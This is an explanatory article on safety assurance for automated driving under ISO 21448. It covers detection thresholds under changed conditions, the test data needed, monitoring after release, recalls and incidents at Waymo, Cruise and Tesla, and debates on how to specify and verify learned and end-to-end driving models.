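At the 1% limit, the spatial threshold from nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five divisions. Thresholds transferred from near to far distance failed in one division on KITTI, and those transferred from far to near failed in three on nuScenes. No threshold failed at 1% after a change of weather. At the exploratory 10% limit, thresholds for at least one indicator failed in at least four of the five divisions after transfers to far distance and to rain.

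Thresholds that still met the 1% limit accepted no more than 29% of the correct detections, and in one transfer they accepted almost none. A frame without accepted detections counts as free of errors, so a detector that reports nothing would meet the limit with an error rate of zero. Even thresholds that Patel and Jung selected in the new condition accepted a median of at most 33% of the correct detections, so the change of condition was not the main reason for these losses, and the 1% limit is probably too strict for these detectors in any condition.

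Researchers usually judge an uncertainty indicator by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Patel and Jung compared it before and after transfers that failed:

| Transfer | AUROC | Share of wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, near to far (spatial) | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
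| nuScenes, clear to rain (existence) | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI (spatial) | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

AUROC fell with distance, but it rose slightly in rain and considerably between the datasets. AUROC does not depend on how common wrong detections are, but the share of accepted detections that are wrong does. For example, a threshold might accept 80% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones. If 30 of 100 detections are wrong, it accepts 56 correct and 6 wrong, so about 10% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 60 are wrong, it accepts 32 correct and 12 wrong, so the share rises to about 27%. In rain, wrong detections also became more concentrated in certain frames, which raised the per-frame average further. Between the datasets, the uncertainty values shifted, so the same threshold accepted 25% of wrong detections on KITTI and 8% on nuScenes.

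### Frames and recorded sequences

A nuScenes scene has about 40 labelled frames over about 20 seconds. A detector that mistakes a parked trailer for a car may repeat the mistake in most of these frames. Without such a trailer, all 40 frames may be free of errors, but the engineers have still learned about only one place in one kind of weather. Splitting frames at random makes this problem worse because it puts nearly identical frames in both the data for selecting a threshold and the data for testing it.

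Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent observations by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. If ρ were 0.5 within each scene, the 6,019 validation frames of nuScenes would be equivalent to about 290 independent ones. Nobody has established ρ for these detectors, and it probably differs between conditions. Gottschalk and colleagues assumed that little correlation remains after 10 metres of driving. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 7 metres between two labelled nuScenes frames, so under this assumption every second frame would be nearly independent. That seems too optimistic for errors caused by rain or by a large parked object. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a stricter method, calculating its confidence intervals by resampling whole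 nuScenes scenes.

The minimum number of independent units comes from the same calculation as in the earlier example of pedestrians in yellow raincoats. It assumes the best possible result, in which no unit contains an accepted wrong detection. For a limit α and an error probability δ, engineers need

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

With α = 1% and an error probability of δ = 5%, selecting a threshold takes 299 sequences. Testing it takes another 368, because Patel and Jung allow only half that error probability for each end of the interval. The total for a single condition is therefore 667 sequences, and more if any of them contains an accepted wrong detection. At 20 seconds each, 667 sequences amount to less than four hours of driving, so the difficulty is recording them on enough separate occasions. If a safety argument relies on ten conditions and the developers want a 5% error probability for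 all of them together, each test needs 597 sequences instead of 368.

Counted in sequences, neither the nuScenes validation set (150 scenes) nor the KITTI set (45 drives) was large enough to show that any of the three target limits was met. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided, all of them applicable on nuScenes at the exploratory 10% limit, and no threshold failed. The test data contained at most 12 rain scenes, and even 12 scenes without errors would have shown only that the share of wrong detections in rain was below about 26%.

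*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) describes the sample sizes for a similar calculation more optimistically, as practically manageable. Collecting a few thousand samples is manageable if each comes from a separate encounter, but much harder if each requires a separate drive in rain.

### Limits of the study

Patel and Jung tested one detector architecture, one class of object and one way of estimating uncertainty. They trained the nuScenes networks for about half the usual time, and the ensemble found 40% of the labelled cars, which included distant and hidden ones. If a threshold accepts 29% of those detections, the planner receives about one labelled car in nine. Results for a well-trained production detector could be quite different.

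The rain results are particularly uncertain. Patel and Jung identified rain scenes by the word "rain" in the scene descriptions, which does not show how heavy the rain was or whether it was still falling or the road was just wet. The rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the additional errors. All five divisions used the same recordings, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

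The study did not derive its limits from a vehicle-level criterion. With ten accepted cars per frame and ten frames per second, a 1% share of wrong detections allows about one wrong detection every second. A car that averages 50 km/h and may brake falsely only once per 10 million km could brake for only about one in 720 million of these. Most would be outside its path or last only one frame, but the safety argument would still depend mostly on the planner and tracker. Patel and Jung also say that developers need a second target for missed objects, because rejecting detections can keep real cars from reaching the planner.

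### Statistical guarantees when conditions change

Learn then Test and related methods, such as conformal prediction, provide guarantees that assume new data resemble the data used to set them up. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that a change in weather, lighting or sensors can violate this assumption. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) keeps whole trajectories together when it divides its data, as Patel and Jung did with sequences, but its guarantee still applies only on average, not to a particular scene. A 95% guarantee can therefore hold even if the prediction fails in every foggy scene, provided fog makes up less than 5% of scenes and other failures are rare enough.

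Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a camera detector's confidence threshold on clear days so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. This supports Patel and Jung's finding that a threshold can meet its target after conditions change and still be useless for driving.

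Separate thresholds also require the car to recognise the condition. It can estimate distance from the detected box, but it needs a reliable signal for weather. The weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. Developers can instead choose one threshold that meets the limit in each weather condition, and therefore in any mix of them, but it may reject more correct detections than necessary in good weather.

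Developers can also reweight the old data. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends a guarantee to new conditions when the developers know the correct weights. If heavy rain makes up 2% of the recordings and 10% of driving in a new market, each rain recording gets a weight of five. But reweighting 12 rain recordings adds no new information about rain, and it can't make up for a condition that the developers never recorded.

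Two other papers report more encouraging results, although neither tests a fixed performance target on real roads. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) agree that the usual guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes, and they demonstrate a more robust method in simulation. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports better uncertainty estimates for 3D detectors than competing methods produced, both on ordinary nuScenes data and with ten kinds of simulated sensor corruption. With better estimates, developers could accept more correct detections at the same limit, but they would still have to test the threshold in real rain.

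## Monitoring after release

Some conditions missing from a developer's recordings appear once customers use the function. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers how a manufacturer identifies these conditions and decides how to respond. The clause is about three pages long, with one subclause on topics for observation and another on evaluating and resolving SOTIF issues.

### From a field report to a decision

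The developers of an AEB system would watch for false braking and missed obstacles, and check the assumptions behind their risk estimate, such as how often another vehicle follows closely. If drivers complain that their cars brake under a new type of overhead sign, engineers first look for a broken part or a software bug. If they find neither, the sign is probably a new triggering condition. They then estimate how often cars meet the sign, how often they brake for it and how much harm results, and compare the new total risk with the acceptance criterion.

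If the risk is still acceptable, the engineers can leave the function unchanged and keep monitoring it. If not, the quickest measure is usually to restrict the function, such as by weakening its braking on the affected roads, while they work on an update. They add the sign to the known hazardous scenarios and repeat the process from the analysis in Clause 7 to a new release decision.

A recall is a separate legal step. In the United States, a manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. Functional insufficiencies can qualify as defects even when no part is broken. The remedy can be a software update, which the manufacturer may have installed before filing the report.

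A large fleet can produce evidence quickly. A million cars that each drive 20,000 km a year cover 30 million km, the test distance calculated earlier for AEB, in about 13 hours. If their AEB is exactly at the limit of one false braking per 10 million km, the fleet as a whole will brake falsely five or six times a day. Those events are hard to find because the software classified each obstacle as real when it braked. Engineers have to rely on indirect signs, such as a driver pressing the accelerator while the car is braking. A missed obstacle may leave no sign unless the car crashes. Robotaxi companies have an easier task because they own their cars and can collect the recordings.

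### A fixed network on changing roads

A detector's input changes with what people build, wear and drive, but its network stays the same until the next update. An anti-lock braking controller is less exposed to such change because it works with wheel speeds and brake pressures. Tyres degrade, but the physics of a wheel on wet asphalt will be the same in ten years.

Suppose a detector mistakes one in 1,000 trailers of a new design for an obstacle in the car's lane. At release, a car meets such a trailer once every million km, so this causes one false braking per billion km. If the design becomes popular and cars meet it every 1,000 km, the rate rises to one per million km without any change to the car. That is ten times the limit in the AEB example.

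Companies also change where their cars drive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began freeway service in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). An update can also introduce a new problem, which is how Waymo's trouble with school buses began.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, the software sometimes wrongly calculated that the waiting car was in the way, and the car moved.

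Waymo's recall reports do not use SOTIF terms, so classifying the causes as insufficiencies or triggering conditions is an interpretation. The wrong prediction looks like a performance insufficiency, and the rule that put clearing the way above waiting for the bus looks like a specification insufficiency. The triggering condition was a stopped school bus, though Waymo does not explain how these buses differed from those its cars handled correctly.

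On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus. Engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its safety board reviewed the issue, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall.

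The fix did not end the violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19, five of them after Waymo sent it a reassuring letter on 5 November. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain the case on 12 January 2026 described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

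The scenario was the same as in the recall, but this time a person made the error. SOTIF still applies because the standard covers remote assistance. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo may not compare badly with humans.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Doing so would have been a functional restriction of the kind in Clause 8. The January case happened at 7:55 a.m., while students were boarding.

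In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and the first known case did not lead to a citation.

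### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had even more difficulty with roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events from April and May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and Tiền Phong's Vietnamese news report *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describe 11 more from the autumn.

| 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
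|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones | Freeway restrictions until it has better awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | New restrictions, a software update from 16 June, and a return to freeways from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | A narrower scope of operation on 6 November |
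| 9 November | Three more | Further restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then no freeway service |

Waymo gave two causes for the spring events. Its software failed to recognise some construction zones, which would be a performance insufficiency. It also put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, which looks more like a specification insufficiency. The triggering conditions were closure signs and rows of cones.

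Waymo placed closed lanes in the known, not hazardous area when it returned to freeways in June, but the autumn events showed that they were still hazardous. The June update was supposed to improve recognition, change the priorities and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo does not state in the recall report how many closures it used to test the update. By the calculation used for pedestrians in yellow raincoats, it would need about 3,000 varied closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000.

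On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" and noted that the latest incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. One of these incidents had a different triggering condition, police slowing all lanes of a freeway. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, and, as Rivers reports, was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

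### Flooded roads and hidden people

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. The triggering condition was floodwater on a faster road. Since the detection worked, this appears to be a specification insufficiency in how the planner responds.

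On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The restriction depends on predicting where water will collect, and it apparently missed some places. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Waymo had not finished the permanent remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA asked it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

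The second recall in November involved a police officer directing traffic by hand. According to Tiền Phong, a Waymo car recognised the officer's stop signal and stopped, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove off without a signal to go and collided with another vehicle. The software had not retained the instruction to stop while the officer was out of sight, so the collision would have happened even if a detector had correctly reported every visible officer. The collision took place in May, and Waymo completed the update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo identified no other collision with this cause, but there has been little time to see whether the update works.

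A collision does not always reveal an insufficiency. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating. Nolte and colleagues analyse a similar hypothetical case of a pedestrian behind parked vehicles. The Waymo car had an insufficiency if it was driving too fast for a street with hidden areas and children nearby, but it may not have had one if a careful driver at a suitable speed would also have hit the child.

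### The Cruise dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise stated in its recall filing that the software had classified the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to leave the traffic lane after some side impacts. The wrong classification and the failure to track the woman under the car can be read as performance insufficiencies. Allowing the car to move without confirming that nobody was underneath was arguably a specification insufficiency. The triggering condition was a person knocked in front of the car by another vehicle.

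Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so earlier driving without one would have been weak evidence of safety.

The injury exposed the problem, and Cruise made it worse by not fully reporting the dragging to regulators. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise updated the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision, but it never resumed its driverless service, so there is no evidence from public driverless operation about whether the fix worked.

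### Tesla in reduced visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, in about 2.4 million cars. The agency had learned of four collisions in sun glare, fog or airborne dust from crash reports that Tesla must submit. One of the collisions killed a pedestrian.

The conditions are well-known triggering conditions for a camera. NHTSA is also examining whether the system can detect when its cameras' visibility is too poor and respond appropriately. If it cannot, that would be a further insufficiency. The drivers in the Autopilot cases were inattentive, but even an attentive driver needs to know when the system can no longer detect the road, and the same sun may dazzle the driver too.

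In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system either didn't detect the poor visibility or warned the driver too late. The investigation also covers Tesla's updates for these conditions, so it is too early to say whether any of them fixed the problem.

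### Low crash rates and repeated failures

Waymo's cars seem to crash much less often than human drivers. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 68% fewer crashes per mile in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

The researchers started with crash reports that companies had submitted to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. This eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes. They then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept a crash if an airbag had deployed, for example, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

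Excluding minor incidents matters because companies report much smaller incidents than human drivers do, but deciding which to exclude requires judgement. If human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance, Waymo would have 32. If the researchers had wrongly excluded a fifth of Waymo's comparable crashes, the real figure would be 40, a reduction of 60% rather than 68%. Waymo would still have fewer crashes than human drivers, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

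Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the results showed that these cars were safer "on a limited scale", but that the reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The data end before Waymo began its freeway service and before the software release that caused the school bus problem.

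Waymo's own comparisons are more favourable. Rivers cites its claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though the number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year. Both can happen when a fleet grows; for example, if the rate falls by a quarter while the distance driven quadruples, crashes triple.

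A low average can also coexist with a serious weakness in one scenario, as these invented figures show:

| Per 10 million km | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 40 | 13 |
| Closed lanes on the route | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Closed lanes entered | 0.1 | 10 |
| Resulting crashes, at one per 100 entries | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The robotaxis enter closed lanes 100 times as often as human drivers, but this accounts for less than 1% of their crashes, so fixing it would hardly change their average crash rate. Road workers in those lanes may still face a much higher risk than before, which is the kind of risk transfer that Koopman objects to.

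Crash counts would also be slow to reveal the weakness. On average, the fleet would drive 100 million km before its first crash in a closed lane, but only 1 million km before it first entered one. Waymo's closed-lane events caused no collisions, so a crash study would not include them. This is a strong reason to monitor hazardous behaviour as well as harm.

Because cars in a fleet share software, they can also repeat the same mistake within hours, as seven did on 18 May. Monitoring has to be fast enough for the operator to restrict the whole fleet after the first few events. Waymo's restrictions for closed lanes were too late or too narrow several times.

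### Plans for behavioural requirements

US federal safety standards mostly cover a vehicle's equipment and crash protection, not how an automated vehicle drives. NHTSA therefore deals with driving behaviour mainly through investigations and recalls, often after something has gone wrong. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency now plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. It will first seek public and industry comments, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

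Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants objective standards so that manufacturers can be certain whether a vehicle complies. The UN approach instead centres on the manufacturer's safety case. NHTSA is also proposing to remove requirements written for human drivers, such as the one for a manual brake pedal.

Tests of this kind could catch a planner that always drives through deep water, but they are less likely to catch occasional perception errors. A car that enters one closed lane in 50 would pass a test with 20 closures about two-thirds of the time. If NHTSA published the exact layouts, developers could also train their systems on them, and a pass would be weaker evidence of how the car performs on other roads. More runs and varied, unpublished layouts would help, but they would make the test more expensive and its result harder to predict. NHTSA intends to keep using recalls and enforcement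 for individual incidents alongside the new standards.

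## Whether following the standard assures a learned driving system

ISO 21448 lets each company choose and justify its own criteria, whereas NHTSA's planned tests would set the same pass mark for every manufacturer. Critics doubt that following the standard is enough to make a learned driving system safe, and some also object to its structure and its definition of safety.

### Objectives without fixed methods

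Developers who follow ISO 21448 choose the acceptance rationale, the confidence level and the test methods themselves. In the earlier AEB example, the choice of rationale alone could move the limit from one false braking per 40,000 km to one per 200 billion km. Two manufacturers could therefore both conform to the standard while selling systems with very different levels of safety. Real differences are probably much smaller because customers would reject the worse system, but the standard does little to limit them.

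Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) make a more specific objection in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. For Level 3 and above, ISO suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk limit down into targets that engineers can verify on components. Werling and colleagues find that ISO 21448 "stays vague" about how to do this and merely mentions essential statistical methods such as stochastic simulation. ISO/PAS 8800 does not help, because it assumes engineers have already derived the targets under the older standards. Salay and colleagues had noticed a similar gap in safety cases for perception and proposed a template for the missing argument, the Integration Safety Case for Perception.

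The best reply is that a fixed method would soon be out of date. Tests designed for the image detectors of 2019 would be of limited use for today's driving models. An assessor can also examine the developers' argument without a prescribed method. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes one approach, Assurance 2.0, in which people look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be wrong. If developers claim that a detector meets its limit in rain, a defeater could be that their recordings contain only 12 rain scenes. The developers would then have to answer the objection or collect more data.

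This works only if the assessor has grounds for rejecting a weak argument. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) warn that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to interpret definitions in whatever way costs least. An assessor may also approve a consistent argument that rests on the wrong criterion. *Safe AI* (2022) attributes unsuitable acceptance criteria to "semantic gaps", the differences between what people want from a system and what they manage to specify.

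### BMW's own framework

Werling and colleagues describe how BMW dealt with the missing method for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The engineers estimated how reliable the system's parts were and how often hazardous scenarios occurred, then combined these estimates in simulation to calculate the residual risk.

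A simplified example shows how this can reduce testing. Three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail is

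p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system. Testing the sensors separately therefore takes about a hundredth of the data.

The saving depends on assuming that the sensors fail independently. Even if no two sensors failed together in the 1,000 encounters, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that joint failures occur in less than about 0.3% of encounters, a limit about 270 times the calculated probability. Werling and colleagues call independence a first assumption, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance.

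Werling and colleagues also object to dividing the work between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. At Levels 0 to 2, a simple limit on steering force can prevent the most dangerous errors, and the driver can probably correct the rest. Developers might then accept one lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours, a rate they can check in road tests. From Level 3, the same perception components have to meet strict requirements for both faults and performance. Two separate processes duplicate work and can leave it unclear who is responsible for a problem. Werling and colleagues accept ISO's reason for the division, that the two kinds of problem need different measures, but say that much of the development work is the same.

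BMW's system received regulatory approval, so a manufacturer can fill the gap. However, the account comes from BMW and its partners, and Werling and colleagues warn that the numbers in their examples are not always realistic. Another manufacturer could fill the gap differently and reach a lower level of safety.

### Driving models without separate stages

End-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path or steering commands, lack the separate sensing and planning stages that engineers verify under ISO 21448. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is an end-to-end model that also handles language and may explain its decisions in words. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that engineers can secure the parts of a system independently if the interfaces between them are fixed and each part performs to its specification. Without those interfaces, engineers cannot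 obtain much of the evidence for a SOTIF argument.

For example, the detector's target derived earlier was 100,000 times less strict than the vehicle's, because the planner and the radar stopped most of the detector's errors. An end-to-end model may have no intermediate output to test against the easier target, so engineers would have to test the whole vehicle against the stricter one. An independent safety check outside the model could restore part of the division of the target between components. *UniSTPA* (2025), a safety analysis framework for end-to-end driving, includes a safety monitor and a safety response in its control loop.

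Nolte and colleagues give the best reply, although it is not specific to end-to-end models. They argue that engineers can analyse hazards in the vehicle's behaviour before deciding how to build the system. Driving too fast past parked vehicles is hazardous whether a separate planner or a single network sets the speed. Hazard identification, acceptance criteria, tests of the complete vehicle and field monitoring therefore still apply.

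Finding the cause of a failure is harder still. Engineers can add fog to the images and observe that the car no longer stops, but they cannot easily tell whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and chose the wrong action. The remedy depends on which happened, since better cameras might solve the first problem but not the second.

### Scenario-specific limits for a VLA model

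In *When and How Severely* (June 2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA applied part of the SOTIF analysis to Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model with 10 billion parameters. The model outputs a planned path of 64 points and a reason, such as slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

The researchers altered each of 1,996 recorded driving clips in eight ways, which gave 15,968 tests: four strengths of random noise, two densities of fog, and darker and brighter images. They measured noise by σ, the standard deviation of the random changes to the pixels, and used values of 10, 30, 50 and 70. The noise limit was the highest σ at which the average error in the planned path stayed less than 15% above its value for clean images. For all clips together, the limit was 50.

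The researchers also examined the 34% of tests in which the altered images changed the model's explanation. The path shifted about five times as far in these tests as in the others. They sorted the shifts into six bands and counted the top two as high severity.

| Scenario | Clips | Noise limit (95% interval) | High-severity share of tests with a changed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving slightly to the right | 7 | 30 (30 to 70) | 13.6% |
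| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 (10 to 70) | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30 to 70) | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 (30 to 70) | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 (50 to 70) | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 (50 to 70) | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 (50 to 70) | 8.8% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that developers need both a noise limit and a severity figure for each scenario. The model tolerated more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, but its errors there were more often severe. This is plausible because a traffic light is easy to detect despite noise, but if the model misreads it, the car may not stop.

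The evidence for different noise limits is fairly weak. Every interval in the table includes the common limit of 50. Without the clips that belonged to none of the seven scenarios, the average error at a σ of 70 was 2.214 metres, and the maximum allowed was 2.209. The common limit would have been 70 if the error had been about 5 millimetres smaller. The 15% rule also allows larger increases where the model is already less accurate, so the error could grow by 37 centimetres at stop signals but only 20 in lane keeping.

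The stop-signal and lane-keeping tests differ more clearly in severity. High-severity shifts with a changed explanation occurred in about 3% of all stop-signal tests and 0.8% of lane-keeping tests. But a large shift in the path is not necessarily dangerous, and the study included no data on collisions or traffic violations to compare the shifts with.

They assign their results to the clauses on the ODD, triggering conditions, severity, acceptance and release, so the vocabulary of ISO 21448 can still describe such a model. However, they do not establish how to derive a permitted share of severe errors from an acceptable level of risk, the step that Werling and colleagues found missing. A changed explanation would also be hard to use as a warning on the road, because the car has no clean version of a noisy image to compare it with.

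Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that automotive safety standards do not yet cover VLA planners. But the scope of ISO 21448 seems wide enough to include them, since it covers AI-based algorithms at Levels 1 to 5. Developers lack guidance on analysing a system without separate stages.

### Insufficiency without a complete specification

Engineers can call an error an insufficiency only if they know what the function should have done, but a learned function has no complete specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers such a specification infeasible in all but the most trivial uses of machine learning. Critics can therefore argue that whether a detection error counts as an insufficiency depends on what the developers are willing to accept.

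In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much a missing specification affects the methods in ISO 26262. They gave more weight to methods that ISO recommends more strongly:

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the program | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the program | 26% | 97% |

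The lack of a specification is therefore the main obstacle for engineers who test a neural network, and their inability to read the network hardly hinders them. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of which methods apply. Salay and Czarnecki also point out that a reviewer of a pedestrian detector can recognise bad logic without a specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like.

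Nolte and colleagues report Koopman's objection that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The Vee is the V-model, the process of stepwise specification and testing that engineers follow under ISO 26262. Koopman argues that the rigour of this process gives engineers good reason to expect a safe product before the final tests, which then confirm or refute that expectation.

The earlier test of 30 million km shows why prior expectations matter. A car ten times better than the limit has a 74% chance of passing, and a car at the limit has a 5% chance. If nine in ten designs entering the test are the better kind and the rest are at the limit, about 99% of the designs that pass will be the better kind. If only one in ten is, the figure falls to about 62%. Passing the test therefore justifies much less confidence in a design when the development process gives engineers less reason to expect a good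 one.

Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning is only part of the problem, because developers of a rule-based car can't foresee everything it will meet on the road either. But they concede that some difficulties, such as the opacity of neural networks, are specific to AI.

Burton's answer is to specify limits on the model's behaviour instead of every correct output. He calls this a safety contract:

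for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A stands for assumptions about the situation, M(i) is the learned system's output, and G is a guarantee that this output must meet. For example, A could be that a pedestrian is within 50 metres and at least half visible, and G that the detector never misses that pedestrian in more than two successive images. Four misses in a row at 30 metres would then be an insufficiency, but a miss at 80 metres would not. Guarantees can also cover false detections, robustness to small changes and the reliability of confidence values.

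Nobody can prove the contract for every input. Burton therefore considers the system acceptably safe if

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability. He admits that developers can never know exactly how often each input occurs on the road, so any measured failure rate is approximate.

The contract gives "insufficiency" a definite meaning, but developers can still write a bad contract. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example requirement that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that draws boxes around only people's heads would meet this requirement, as would one that reports nobody. Developers also need requirements for boxes that are too small and people who are missed.

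Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, treat perception as a kind of measurement and propose using its uncertainty to define safety requirements. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a more formal "perception contract", which gives, for each true state, a set of outputs that includes everything the perception module may produce in the chosen environment. If a car is 30 metres ahead, the set might contain all estimates from 28 to 33 metres. Engineers can then check whether the controller remains safe for every estimate in the set. The contract suits measurement errors better than missed objects, because a set that includes "no car" may leave the controller with no safe way to drive.

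Even a good contract rests on assumptions about the road that may be wrong or go out of date. Burton therefore argues that a perfect assurance argument is impossible at design time and that developers also need continuous monitoring in the field.

### Safety beyond injuries and rates

Koopman and Widen argue that existing definitions of safety are too narrow for driverless cars. ISO 21448 considers only harm to people, but a driverless car can also cause serious problems without hitting anyone. Emergency services in San Francisco first reported 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later reported 74. Other robotaxis dragged fallen power lines down a street or stopped together when a concert overloaded the mobile network. Koopman and Widen conclude that safety should mean satisfying a set of constraints, and that sufficiently low risk is only one of them.

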